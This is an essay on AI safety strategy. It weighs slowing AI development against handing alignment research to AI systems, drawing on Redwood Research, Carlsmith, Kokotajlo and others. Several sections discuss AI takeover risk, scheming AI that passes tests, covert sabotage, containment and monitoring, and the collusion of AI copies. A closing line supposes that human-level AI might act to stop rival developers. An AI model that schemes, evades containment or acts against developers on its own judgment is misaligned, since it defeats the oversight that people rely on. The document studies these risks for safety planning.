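Slow takeoffs may also help less than they seem to. If capability research is hard because small experiments and theory are poor guides to large models, alignment research will probably be hard for the same reason. S and E would then rise together, so the window would last longer but there would be more safety work to do. With E at 1 million and S at 250,000, the necessary share is 20%, and it is still 20% if both are four times as large.

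The link could fail if intelligence has a simple core that AI can discover mostly by reasoning, because capability might then advance quickly without making alignment any easier. But where the link holds, a forecast of takeoff speed alone doesn't help much in predicting whether there will be enough safety work. The ratio of S to E matters more, and nobody has measured it.

### When the safety tax is highest

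That ratio is one way to express the *safety tax*, the extra effort or time that safety requires compared with the effort spent on capability. If safety needs 250,000 labor-years and capability uses 1 million, the tax is 25%, and a company has to give safety 20% of its total labor.

Progress in most technologies does little to change people's ability to meet such a tax, but AI could do safety research and negotiate treaties. The tax falls if AI automates safety research before capability research, and rises if capability research comes first. AI that helps rivals coordinate could also make a high tax easier to meet, if it arrives before the tax peaks.

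One theory is that the risk of AI takeover peaks when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. Systems about as capable as people would struggle to take over because they would need an independent source of power, and running a leading AI project in secret takes a very large number of chips. They might instead try to influence an AI company from inside, but the company would control the hardware and could look for signs of interference.

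AI somewhat beyond human ability would have more ways to succeed, while the science of aligning it might still be immature. Capability research is also most likely to outpace safety research at this stage, because AI might be superhuman at research with clear measures of success but still poor at the philosophical judgment that some safety work needs. Before this stage, both kinds of research advance at roughly human speed, and after it, AI may be able to automate almost any field.

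Under the theory, the tax should fall again by the time of very strong superintelligence, because earlier AI would have worked out general methods, leaving less to discover for each new system. This is the least secure part of the theory. One critic gave only a 30% to 40% chance that superintelligence, even if it were trying to do what its developers wanted, would be competent enough at philosophy to avoid catastrophe unless they made a special effort. The researcher who proposed the theory was not very confident in it either.

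If the need for safety work peaks, the average share of labor a company spends on safety can be misleading. Suppose AI passes through three stages that each take 100 units of capability research, and safety needs 5 units in the first stage, 100 in the second and 15 in the third. A company that always gives safety a third of its labor provides 50 units per stage, or 150 in total, which is more than the 120 needed. But it provides only half of what the second stage needs. Work from the first stage can help fill that gap only if researchers could foresee what the second would need.

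The peak could easily fall near or just past the closing threshold, since mildly superintelligent AI may be able to disempower people. In that case, work done in the window has to cover problems that will be worst as the window closes. A company that waits until those problems are obvious before raising the safety share would probably be too late.

### Who would assign the labor?

Cotra would like companies to raise the share they devote to safety gradually as AI improves, so they don't have to make a huge change at the most difficult moment. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, she also wanted companies to report honestly how much human labor, AI labor and fine-tuning they devote to safety. Without such figures, outsiders couldn't tell a company that devotes 20% to safety from one that devotes 0.1%.

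A government could require a minimum share for safety work, but it would have to decide what counts. Fixing a model that cheats on its training tasks, for example, makes it both safer and a better product. Cotra thinks enforcement would take regulators with deep technical knowledge, whom governments don't really have now. If companies instead agreed among themselves to spend half their computing power on safety, they might break antitrust law.

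Charitable funders could also buy AI labor for safety if they decided quickly enough. When Cotra gave the interview, a typical grant at Open Philanthropy started with a junior employee and passed through two to four layers of approval. She doubted this process would suit a billion-dollar purchase of AI labor. A funder might also hesitate because it feared spending billions on a false alarm.

A funder with the money ready might still be unable to buy AI labor, because a company with a large lead could keep its best models to itself, or charge a very high price because it wanted the chips for its own research. Cotra suggests that funders protect themselves by investing in companies that gain when chips become expensive, or by buying chips and renting them out until the window opens. Funders who owned chips would still need permission to run the best models on them.

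## Does a short window favor delay?

A short window makes extra time more valuable, but it also leaves less time to arrange a delay. The case for delay therefore depends on how much delay people can get, when they use it and how much they have prepared.

### Why a year may be too short

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects alignment to take more than a year to solve. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he gives scheming as a main reason, because developers can't rely on finding and fixing faults that an AI hides. Interruptions also add time, because the path to superintelligence may include several changes of method, each with several training runs, and developers may have to stop and redo some of those runs. Safety measures that use computing power would make the remaining runs longer.

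Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could finish the job even in a decade. But he finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers, each as good as a person and 100 times as fast, could do it in a few years. So he wants the delay largely to get trustworthy AI labor and use it.

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, also wants to slow down now. According to Tom Reed's summary of a podcast interview, Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. He thinks the companies' alignment plans might work, but sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working as AI goes from human-level to superhuman.

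Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, argues in his March 2026 essay on restraint that even if AI does nearly all the alignment research, it still matters how much time it has for that research. He writes that if people accept that humanity would lose control in some realistic scenarios unless it slowed down, but still oppose slowing down, their plan in those scenarios is to die.

Cotra, who would stretch a twelve-month takeoff to ten or twenty years, told 80,000 Hours that such preferences depend heavily on forecasts. People who fear an explosive takeoff want to slow it to about ten years, while some who want to speed AI up expect its benefits to take 50 or 100 years to spread and would like to cut that to 35. Some of the disagreement about delay therefore comes from different expectations of how fast AI would change the world without it.

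One proposal deals with this by making the delay conditional. If AI seemed likely to go from matching human experts to far surpassing them in less than about two and a half years, developers would slow down enough to make it take that long. Otherwise they would carry on. The researcher who proposed this expects that, by default, there would be a few months for alignment work at that stage, with perhaps 7% of the effort going to it. A delay could increase this to two years and 70% of the effort. The researcher guesses that this would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a half or a third.

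A skeptic in the same discussion put the risk of extinction from AI within 30 years at about 4% and doubted that a one-year pause would reduce it much. The skeptic argued that safety research depends on learning from AI in real use, which a pause would interrupt. The reply was that a fast takeoff would interrupt it too, since each kind of system would be replaced within months. Companies could also keep finding new uses for existing models during a pause. This is a good reply if takeoff is fast, but it gives the skeptic no reason to support a pause if takeoff is slow.

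### What Plan A would do with ten years

*AI 2040: Plan A* is the most detailed proposal for a long delay. In it, the United States and China postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year." The newsletter Planned Obsolescence describes the plan as an arms control deal that would let each country take the time it needs without worrying that the other was cutting corners.

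Kokotajlo, another co-author, reduces the plan to four principles:

- Buy time by preventing an intelligence explosion.
- Make AI research public, including how companies train their models.
- Spread the technology widely, so that other companies and countries catch up.
- Keep the progress reversible in case the deal breaks down.

There would be no single world regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies and be able to check what the others were doing.

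In the scenario, AI keeps improving for most of the decade, reaches the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, and then stops there while people and AI work on alignment. The pause can continue if they haven't solved it. Whether the pause falls inside the window depends on the countermeasures. An enormous population of AI experts might already be able to disempower humanity. If so, people would have to trust those systems throughout the pause.

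The plan's authors give something like it a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He supports the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse. Under current conditions, he thinks AI would more likely than not turn on people.

### How much delay is worth having?

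Delay has a downside even if everyone cooperates, because safe superintelligence might cure diseases and prevent other disasters. Carlsmith estimates that a person's average risk of dying is now about 0.75% a year, and that the risk of something other than AI ending humanity's future is about 0.1% a year. If safe superintelligence removed both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk from misaligned AI by more than the risk from waiting.

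Carlsmith discusses an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considers only people alive today and uses a death rate of 2.5% a year. Bostrom concludes that a delay of more than a few years would rarely be in those people's interest. Carlsmith thinks this death rate is much too high, and he also gives a lot of weight to future generations.

A rough calculation shows how much these choices matter. Take a 20% risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, and count each year of delay as worthwhile if it lowers that risk by at least as much as it costs:

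| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Present people, 2.5% cost | Present people, 0.75% cost | Humanity's future, 0.1% cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | no delay | 10 years | 29 years |
| One-half | 3 years | 4 years | 7 years |

If AI labor speeds up safety research, the first years of delay achieve more, and there is less reason to extend the delay for decades. With human researchers alone, progress might be so slow that a short delay would achieve little. Carlsmith expects a delay of at least a few years to be worthwhile under many assumptions. But he criticizes advocates who would pause over a risk of 1% or less without asking how fast the risk is falling, or who would wait for something close to proof before resuming.

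The table assumes that the easiest gains come first, which may be wrong if a good outcome requires solving several problems. Suppose there are four independent problems, each with a 50% chance of being solved today, 75% after ten years and 87.5% after twenty. The chance of solving all four rises from 6% to 32% and then to 59%, so the second decade helps slightly more than the first.

Real delays would have other drawbacks. Carlsmith worries most that enforcing an international slowdown would concentrate power, for instance by merging AI development into one project or relying on one country's military dominance. He also worries about democracies giving up a lead to authoritarian rivals. Plan A would deliberately let other countries catch up, which Kokotajlo counts as a benefit because it prevents a few companies or leaders from controlling all the most capable AI. People who agree about the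 danger of misalignment could reasonably disagree about whether that benefit is worth giving up a lead.

### When to use a limited delay

If developers can get only so much delay, they have to choose when to use it. For illustration, assume that the window opens in a year and would last another year. AI makes safety research 4 times as fast in the first half of the window and 20 times as fast in the second. Developers have 12 months of delay, which they could use now, spread evenly over the two years, or save for the second half of the window. The table gives the extra safety research in months of work at today's pace:

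| Use of the 12 months | AI speeds up research 4 and then 20 times | Human review limits the speedup to 2 times |
|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 12 | 12 |
| Slow down throughout | 78 | 18 |
| Stop late in the window | 240 | 24 |

Stopping late is best in both columns if developers actually stop. In the first column, a late stop is worth more on average than a certain stop today, even if it has only a 6% chance of happening. In the second, it needs a better than 50% chance. Work that AI can't speed up, such as waiting for a vaccine factory, gains the same 12 months in every case.

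The comparison leaves out two dangers of waiting. Developers might misjudge the closing threshold and stop after they have passed it. They would also be running more dangerous AI for the whole pause. Slowing down throughout protects somewhat against both, because it doesn't depend on choosing the right moment.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* gives different answers for different amounts of time:

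- With a small amount, developers should probably use relatively more of it at the highest level of capability that they can make somewhat safe.
- With about ten years, they should slow down somewhat throughout, spend some of the time at the highest level before handoff, and leave some for the AI systems that take over the work.
- With decades, they could slow all progress, or stop right away and spend much of the time on alternatives such as enhancing human intelligence.

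Redwood Research also expects that it will be easier to gain more time once AI is more capable, though it isn't sure. This fits the example above, where a small delay is most valuable if it comes late. A delay of decades is different because people could also use it to reduce earlier risks and to try approaches that don't depend on AI labor.

Cotra treats a pause as a matter of degree. She expects that, by default, AI companies will put almost all their AI labor into making more and better AI. A complete pause would reduce that share to zero, but companies could choose any share in between and move the rest to protective work. That decision would supply labor for safety and also cause part of the delay.

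### Why management may matter more than length

Thomas Kwa, who built METR's simpler forecasting model, thinks good management matters much more than the length of a pause. If a government ordered a pause late in AI development, Kwa would prefer one year under someone like the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris to three years under the average head of an AI lab. AI would do most of the research, so progress would depend on how capable a system the managers could safely use and how well they understood its findings.

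Kwa illustrates this with three AI systems that speed up research by different amounts but also carry different yearly risks of catastrophe. The last two columns work out what it would take to do 40 years' worth of ordinary research with each:

| Research speed | Yearly risk | Time needed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.2% | 4 years | 0.8% |
| 20 times | 1% | 2 years | 2% |
| 40 times | 5% | 1 year | 5% |

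The length of the window still matters a great deal in Kwa's own example. Managers with four years could do all the research using the safest system, while those with only one year would have to accept the highest risk or settle for less research. But managers could also find ways to speed up the safest system without making it more dangerous, perhaps by training it specifically for alignment work. Kwa expects good management to make research more than ten times as fast as bad management would, and thinks making a pause ten times as long would take immense political will.

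One critic expected disaster as soon as a fixed pause ended, and objected that a three-year pause would then be three times as good as a one-year pause. Another thought AI would probably become dangerous before it doubled the speed of the most important safety research. Kwa replied that AI's research skills were improving faster than its misbehavior was worsening or its capacity for covert sabotage was growing, but admitted that good tests of alignment didn't exist. The lack of good tests weakens the reply, since newer models also show more signs of recognizing tests.

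### The case for stopping before the window

If AI becomes dangerous before it becomes useful for alignment, a plan to stop inside the window will fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute therefore want to stop much earlier. By Carlsmith's account, they would enhance human intelligence first because they think even today's geniuses aren't smart enough to solve alignment.

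*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes how an early stop might work. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computation used to train a model, restrict dangerous research and track AI chips to check compliance. People could keep using today's safe AI.

Stopping early may also be politically easier. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* argues that developers who wait until the last minute will have to weigh a certain loss of profit against an uncertain catastrophe, and will be under great pressure to convince themselves that continuing is safe. By then, AI could also replace human labor cheaply, so stopping would mean giving up far more money than it would today.

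This is a serious problem for the late stop in the table above. However, Carlsmith expects people to take AI more seriously as it affects their lives and as evidence of danger accumulates, so a later stop might be more expensive for a government but have more public support.

Stopping early need not rule out using AI labor later. A commenter on *an ai slowdown is better than a pause* points out that if alignment turned out to need more advanced AI, people could end the pause and raise capabilities slowly. Knowing when to resume would be hard, as is knowing when it is safe to continue during a slowdown. The commenter also thinks people might make progress on alignment theory without better AI, because so little work has gone into it.

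A bigger difficulty is how long the stop would have to last. Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade, since researchers would have to develop it, create the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the work. Copying human brains into computers might avoid some of that wait, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it. AI could help with either route, if people were willing to use it.

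Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could probably stop anyone from building world-ending AI for at least a few years by controlling chips, but he doubts it could do so for decades. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. Progress would probably slow during a pause, but AI researchers could speed it up again. Yudkowsky and Soares answer doubts about feasibility by pointing to the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilized 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money.

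### Is there time to agree?

A fast takeoff makes delay attractive but could also prevent it. If the window lasts six months, and people take two months to recognize it and four to negotiate, they reach an agreement just as the window closes. AI might help them negotiate once it is capable enough, but they would then have only the remaining time to reach and enforce an agreement. Carlsmith notes that restraint depends on the interests and decisions of people and institutions, so AI labor probably can't speed it up as easily as technical research.

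The best answer is to prepare as much as possible. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes," which means creating the ability to slow down if the evidence becomes stronger, without having to decide today that a stop is necessary. Governments could settle what would trigger a slowdown, who would check it and how development would resume. Engineers could build and test verification equipment before anyone needed it.

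According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, Kokotajlo's group estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centers that countries could declare to each other. Equipment for checking them would initially cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center. Kokotajlo also wants kits that let existing data centers run models but not train them. If these estimates are right, money is a minor obstacle, but somebody still has to make the equipment secure enough for two rivals to trust.

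Some steps don't need a treaty. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects this to slow China as well, because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. Carlsmith is also more hopeful about domestic regulation, since a national regulator can review companies' safety evidence without passing their secrets to competitors.

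An international regulator would find that much harder. To approve the next step in an American project, it might need to see the project's most valuable algorithms, and American officials would worry that Chinese inspectors would pass them on. Leaked algorithms would also help secret projects and shorten the pause. Plan A avoids this by making the research public, but the leading country would have to give up much of its advantage.

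Rivals might still agree to delay, because each may prefer to wait if the other does. In Carlsmith's example, a country faces a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does and 10% if neither rushes. The country has a reason to race if its rival is racing, since that lowers the risk from 60% to 50%, but if the rival holds back, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and winning may not be worth that. Each side then mainly needs confidence that the other will wait. The argument fails if either government doesn't believe the risk is real, or prefers a high chance of catastrophe to losing its lead.

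### How fast people moved in 2026

Events in 2026 show that some actors can move quickly but give mixed support to preparing in advance. In February, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which were brakes of the kind Carlsmith recommends. A commitment made before the window is much less useful if whoever made it can withdraw it when it becomes hard to keep.

The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses new commitments that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were making by mid-September. Seven months is quick for the industry to change its public position, but it is longer than some estimates of the entire window. A company acting alone can pause only for as long as its lead lasts, and a proposal to slow down together addresses that weakness. But the proposal doesn't show that the companies would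 keep to a slowdown if one of them pulled ahead.

The American government acted much faster in June. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to the legal publication Lawfare. Anthropic restored them on July 1. This supports the case for preparation, because the department used a power it already had and didn't need a new law. A government that can remove a leading company's best products could probably also enforce a short domestic pause.

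But withdrawing a model from customers doesn't stop a company from training the next one. The action also affected only one company, for less than three weeks, and put no limits on rivals abroad. It did not test whether the government would keep a stop in place for a year while the costs grew.

Diplomacy between the United States and China led only to talks. On September 14, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fears of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' next meeting. After they met later that month, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents. So the governments took only weeks to set up a way to discuss a shared concern.

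Turning the talks into limits has taken longer. When the leaders discussed AI again in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Two months is a third of a six-month window, and the governments would still have had to agree on the limits, install equipment to verify compliance and decide how to respond to violations. The incident channel could help them recognize a danger sooner, but a lasting halt would require each government to hold back its companies even when it suspected the other of cheating.

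## Does a short window favor handing the work to AI?

A short window can make an early handoff the best option left, but it also makes the handoff much more likely to fail. AI systems could get far more done in a few weeks than people could. But people would probably need months to find out whether they can trust those systems, and they may not have that long.

### The case for a rushed handoff

Redwood Research, which calls handoff "deferring to AIs", thinks it is probably the best option if developers are in a great hurry and can't get more time. They would hand over fully to AI systems only slightly more capable than the job requires. Redwood describes the risks as huge and would much rather developers had more time. It doesn't argue directly for handoff under these conditions, but the rest of its essay gives most of the reasoning.

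As AI improves, a company that keeps people in charge of every decision falls behind rivals that don't. At some point, safeguards can also no longer contain the AI, and the window closes. A company that keeps training more capable models after that depends on the models' motives, even if people still officially direct the safety research. It takes on most of the danger of a handoff but gets less safety work done because people slow the AI down.

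After a full handoff, the AI's job would include dealing with outside dangers such as rival projects and engineered disease. Redwood Research imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies working for months at about 50 times human speed. Each copy would do more than 12 years of work in three months.

People would keep the power to correct the AI, change its instructions or shut it down. They would also keep the decisions that depend most on values, such as how to govern the world in the long run. The handoff could happen in stages, with people still choosing the overall strategy after AI has taken over the research. Redwood Research doesn't expect the intermediate stages to last long, because human work would soon be too slow to compete.

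### Why use the least capable AI that can do the job?

Redwood Research would hand the work to AI that roughly matches top human experts in research and judgment, but not to anything qualitatively smarter. Less capable AI is less likely to scheme, and its work is easier to oversee. It is also easier to contain before the handoff, so people can get more supervised work out of it while they prepare.

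Using AI smarter than human experts would save little time, because expert-level AI would already be very fast and most of the delay would come from people. Suppose people need three months to prepare a handoff, and the AI then has to do work that would take people 20 months. Expert-level AI working at 20 times human speed would finish in one month, for a total of four. Smarter AI working at 500 times human speed would finish in about a day, for a total of just over three. That saves less than a month, and the saving disappears if people need an extra month to make the smarter AI trustworthy. The expert-level AI could also decide whether to build something smarter, after much more thought than people have time for.

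Redwood Research also worries that companies will keep making AI more capable while putting off handoff, because handing over sounds scarier than training a better model. A default of handing over near the minimum level would counteract that tendency, though it would not justify handing over before the AI is ready.

The minimum capability needed to take over safety work might not be low, which would weaken this argument. Some safety problems have very little data, so solving them might require AI that learns from a few examples as efficiently as a top expert. An AI that learned this efficiently and trained on far more material than anyone sees in a lifetime might quickly become superhuman at almost everything. Redwood Research guesses that handoff doesn't require such efficient learning, but it isn't confident. If handoff does require it, the first AI able to take over the work would be about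 as dangerous as the AI that the plan tries to avoid.

Developers could lower the minimum by training AI on the skills that would otherwise delay a handoff. Redwood Research suggests training on forecasting, games that require decisions under deep uncertainty, and research tasks that people grade by hand at great expense. This training would build judgment without necessarily making the AI better at everything. The poor results on TASTE suggest that judgment about safety research is one of the skills that most needs such training.

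### AI that improves its successors

The first AI systems to take over the work could be imperfectly aligned, as long as they were good enough to make the next generation more trustworthy and wiser than themselves, and that generation could do the same for the one after it. Redwood Research calls this condition the "Basin of Good Deference", because a system that starts inside it should move toward the center, like a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

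As a rough illustration, if each generation passes on half of its flaws, only about 3% of the first generation's flaws are left after five more generations. If each generation instead adds 20% to what it inherits, the flaws grow to about 2.5 times their original size. A small difference at the start could therefore decide the outcome, especially since each generation would also be more capable of doing damage.

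AI would need more than good intentions to get into the basin. An honest AI with poor strategic judgment might make its successors more capable before it knew how to align them. If AI could be trusted with everything except strategy, people could make the strategic decisions until a later generation of AI was ready to take over. Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but it doesn't know how hard the basin is to reach.

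*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* contains a similar story, in which developers create AI agents that resemble the most trustworthy and competent people alive, then direct them to solve the remaining alignment problems. As with the basin, most of the difficulty is in the first step.

### How much lead would the AI need?

After the handoff, the AI would still have to do extra work to keep each new generation of AI aligned. Redwood Research thinks this work could be negligible, or could be ten times as much as the work on capabilities.

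If the workforce stays the same size, the tax converts directly into time:

extra time needed = safety tax × time that capability research alone would take

Suppose capability research alone would take AI from the handoff level to superintelligence in six weeks. Safety work would add about 11 days if it lengthened this period by 25%, about three months at 200%, and more than a year at 1,000%. A rival that starts at the same point and skips the safety work still finishes in six weeks, so the careful developer needs a lead at least as long as the extra time.

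The developer doesn't need all of that lead on the day of the handoff, because the AI could gain more time afterward. It might help negotiate a slowdown, persuade a government to act, or give rivals better alignment methods. If the AI needs three months and starts with one, it has to gain the other two before that month ends.

Redwood Research expects the tax to fall eventually, partly because this kind of safety work depends more on thinking and less on chips than capability research does. That may be true, but the tax could rise first if the need for safety work peaks at mildly superhuman AI.

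Redwood Research thinks that after a good handoff, the AI would have a more than 90% chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as a month. This is one informed guess, and Redwood puts a question mark after the figure. It also assumes a good handoff, so if the chance of that were 50%, the overall chance of success would be about 45%.

### When to hand over

Developers with a fixed amount of time have to divide it between preparing the AI and letting it work. They should hand over the work when another month of preparation would help less than another month of work by the AI.

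Suppose they spend x months preparing and leave the AI y months. In this invented example,

chance of success = (1 − 0.5 × 2^(−x/3)) × (1 − 0.5 × 2^(−2y))

The first bracket is the chance that the AI is trustworthy and competent when it takes over. It starts at 50%, and every three months of preparation halves the chance that the AI falls short. The second bracket is the chance that such an AI finishes its work in time. It also starts at 50%, but the chance of failure halves about every two weeks because AI works much faster than people. If one month remains after the handoff, the second bracket is 87.5%, close to Redwood Research's estimate.

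The best way to divide the time depends on how much there is:

| Total time | Before handoff | After handoff | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.1 months | 0.9 months | 44% |
| 3 months | 1.7 months | 1.3 months | 61% |
| 6 months | 4.1 months | 1.9 months | 78% |
| 12 months | 9.2 months | 2.8 months | 93% |

If developers have twelve months in all and have prepared for six, they should keep preparing. A seventh month would raise the chance of a good start from 87.5% to 90% and barely reduce the AI's chance of finishing. By ten months, they have prepared for slightly too long. An eleventh month would raise the chance of a good start by only one percentage point but cut the AI's chance of finishing from 97% to 87.5%.

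A short window favors an early handoff. If developers have one month in total, the best plan is to hand the work to AI after about two days. Spending the whole month on preparation would reduce the chance of success to 30%, because the AI would have no time to use its speed. But the early handoff still fails 56% of the time, compared with 7% when developers have a year.

With a twelve-month window, handing the work to AI immediately would give a 50% chance of success, because the extra time would come too late to improve the starting point. Generalizing from the one-month case to favor early handoff would therefore give up most of the benefit of a longer window.

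The example assumes that preparation works fairly well. If preparation took a year to halve the chance of a bad start, developers with twelve months would succeed about 70% of the time, and those with one month would succeed 44% of the time. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, and developers may still not know when they have to choose.

The timing rule also doesn't determine whether developers should hand over at all. A 44% chance of success is better than letting a reckless rival go first with a 30% chance, but worse than a 60% chance from a slowdown that rivals would agree to. Even two extra months raise the figure in the table from 44% to 61%, so developers who expect to have only one month should try hard to get more time before deciding how to divide it.

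Redwood Research adds that a possible failure is a poor reason to wait if developers would notice it quickly and it would do little harm. In that case, they could let the AI start while people continued their own work, then compare the results. Preparation is most valuable against failures that people would notice too late.

### Does alignment have to come first?

Some critics would say the plan gets the order wrong, because it relies on AI to solve alignment, but people can't safely rely on that AI until they have solved alignment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute takes the firmest position. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) quotes its view that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until people have solved the problem. The institute's essay *The Problem* explains that its researchers expect human extinction if anyone builds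 superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

The reply is that before a handoff, developers only need expert-level AI that isn't scheming and will try hard at work nobody can check, not a solution to the whole problem. Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely foolish to give up on AI labor now, since it may be the most powerful tool available, though also the most dangerous. He would want much stronger evidence before relying only on human researchers or a long pause.

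This reply makes the first task smaller without showing that anyone can do it. Carlsmith also acknowledges that people should be skeptical of plans to race to the brink and brake at the last moment. The objection gets stronger as the window gets shorter, because most of the work that has to come first is preparation, which a short window cuts. With a month left, developers might have to hand the work to whatever AI they already had.

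Two participants in an online discussion disagreed about whether it is more realistic to align AI without slowing down or to coordinate a long pause. One thought that even with AI help, people would be very unlikely to align an intelligence explosion running at full speed, and that using AI to coordinate a longer pause would be much easier. The other guessed that if developers put 5% of their effort into well-chosen alignment work, they would have about an even chance of avoiding an AI takeover without slowing down. This participant also thought a ten-year delay might be much harder to get than a two-year one. Both put the chance of a lead of more than a year at about 25%.

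*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* also disputes the institute's position from the other side, arguing that even if every AI system were aligned, a large group of them could still behave badly together. This applies directly to a handoff, which might involve 100,000 copies working with little human contact. Redwood Research recognizes this problem and worries that copies could spread delusions to one another or form echo chambers. It suggests using a varied population of AI systems that monitor each other, but variety is hard to achieve when most copies come from the same model.

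### What if the AI is scheming?

Redwood Research mostly sets scheming aside in its plan because it assumes developers will deal with it separately. That is reasonable for an essay about other problems, but it leaves out one of the main ways a rushed handoff could fail.

Redwood Research thinks that, by default, somewhat more of the danger comes from AI that isn't wise, competent or aligned enough than from AI that schemes. A careful developer with several months of lead can fix many of the ordinary weaknesses through preparation, so most of the remaining danger would be undetected scheming. Ruling that out would be most of the work needed to become, say, 95% confident in a handoff.

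Suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI is a schemer and passes every test, and that nothing developers do in the available time changes this. With one month available, the chance of success in the example falls from 44% to 35%, and with twelve months it falls from 93% to 74%. The best time to hand over stays the same, because the added risk doesn't depend on how developers divide their time. If preparation could reduce the risk, developers should prepare for longer.

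The main reply to this objection is that developers can hand the work to less capable AI, which is less likely to scheme. They could also keep it contained during training and while they use it to investigate scheming. Market pressure won't weed out schemers, because a schemer that is waiting for its chance looks at least as good to customers as an honest system.

Redwood Research suggests that with little enough time, it could make sense to hand the work over to AI that is probably scheming. This would be a desperate gamble for a developer that expected an even worse outcome otherwise. The logic is sound but risky to apply, because a company could easily exaggerate how reckless its rival is or how little time remains, and it probably couldn't take back control after discovering its mistake. Redwood Research itself doesn't consider recovery from a handoff to scheming AI promising.

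### What if nobody can check the work?

Even without scheming, AI could hand its developers a convincing safety argument that is wrong. A summary from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives four reasons why people might miss more errors in AI research than in human research:

- Training rewards AI for work that reviewers accept, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones reviewers miss.
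- AI makes unfamiliar kinds of mistakes.
- Some of its arguments may be too difficult for people to evaluate.
- Many copies share the same weights and training data, so they may all make the same mistake.

In most fields, later experiments or failures in use would expose an error in the research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that alignment can't safely rely on these checks, because the first clear evidence of an error might be a catastrophe.

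Carlsmith would start with research that people can check through experiments or formal proofs. AI could do a huge amount of this work, and people could use the results to help automate conceptual research, which is harder to check. The first step is plausible given the successes Chen and colleagues had with measurable failures. The second step depends on whether people can learn from the checkable research how to judge the conceptual research.

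Redwood Research proposes several ways to test AI on work that resembles the real task but is easier to judge. Developers could train a model on data that excludes recent discoveries in a field such as string theory, then see whether it makes sensible progress toward them. They could ask it to reproduce unpublished alignment research. They could also weaken the supervision used in training and measure how much the AI's behavior gets worse. If the behavior barely changes, there is more reason to hope the AI will behave well when people can't supervise it at all.

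A trial run could last a fifth as long as the real job, or about 18 days for a three-month handoff. In that time, each AI copy working at 50 times human speed would do two and a half years of work. But people might then need many months to judge the results, since checking a conceptual argument can take almost as long as developing it.

These replies are good if developers have a few years. If developers have only a few months, Redwood Research expects the testing to be "a huge mess", because it depends on human judgment that AI can't easily speed up. With one month, they couldn't even finish reviewing a serious trial. So the tests answer the objection least well when the case for a quick handoff is strongest.

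Human experts also disagree about how to handle AI risk, so it is unclear whose judgment the AI should have. Redwood Research doesn't think it has to resolve this, because evidence would settle many disputes and a large AI workforce could pursue several approaches at once. It accepts that poor judgment might make the work five times slower. That would be tolerable with a long lead, but it would reduce a month's lead to the equivalent of six days.

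### What if the company ignores the AI's advice?

A trustworthy AI might conclude that the company should slow down. The company's leaders could understand this warning and still refuse, or order the AI to continue as fast as possible. Redwood Research gives the example of leaders who prefer a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% chance of AI takeover, to a 20% chance of building it safely.

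The problem could start before the handoff. An honest AI with good judgment might tell employees that their company has been reckless. Executives would then have a reason to train the AI to be less candid, or to avoid giving it such good judgment. Either choice would make the AI worse to rely on.

One reply is that a handoff would lose only some of its value if the company ignored the AI's advice. The AI could still do safety research while the company raced ahead, and it might find methods that require so little extra time and effort that even reckless leaders would use them. This helps if the safety tax is low. But if the AI needs three months and the company gives it one, good advice doesn't make up for the missing two months.

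A better protection would be to decide in advance who receives the AI's advice and who can act on it. For example, a company could let an outside assessor read the AI's warnings, or give a regulator the power to order a halt. But the company would have to commit to this before the advice became expensive to follow, and it could later withdraw a voluntary commitment, as Anthropic did with its pause commitments.

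### AI in charge might choose delay

Delay and handoff can lead to each other. Under Redwood Research's plan, the AI's job includes buying time and deciding when to make AI more capable, so a good AI might recommend a pause as soon as it takes over the work. During a long pause, people would probably leave more and more of the alignment research to AI, which could turn the pause into a gradual handoff.

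The two participants who disagreed about alignment discovered some of this overlap. The one who favored handoff described a path that takes about two years of lead:

1. Developers raise AI to roughly the level of top experts and keep it contained.
2. They use AI labor to reduce the risk of scheming.
3. They relax the safeguards as trust grows.
4. They hand over, and the AI aligns its successors.

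The critic replied that several years without superintelligence was already the kind of delay they meant. They also expected human-level AI to try to stop anyone, including AI systems at other companies, from building something much smarter.

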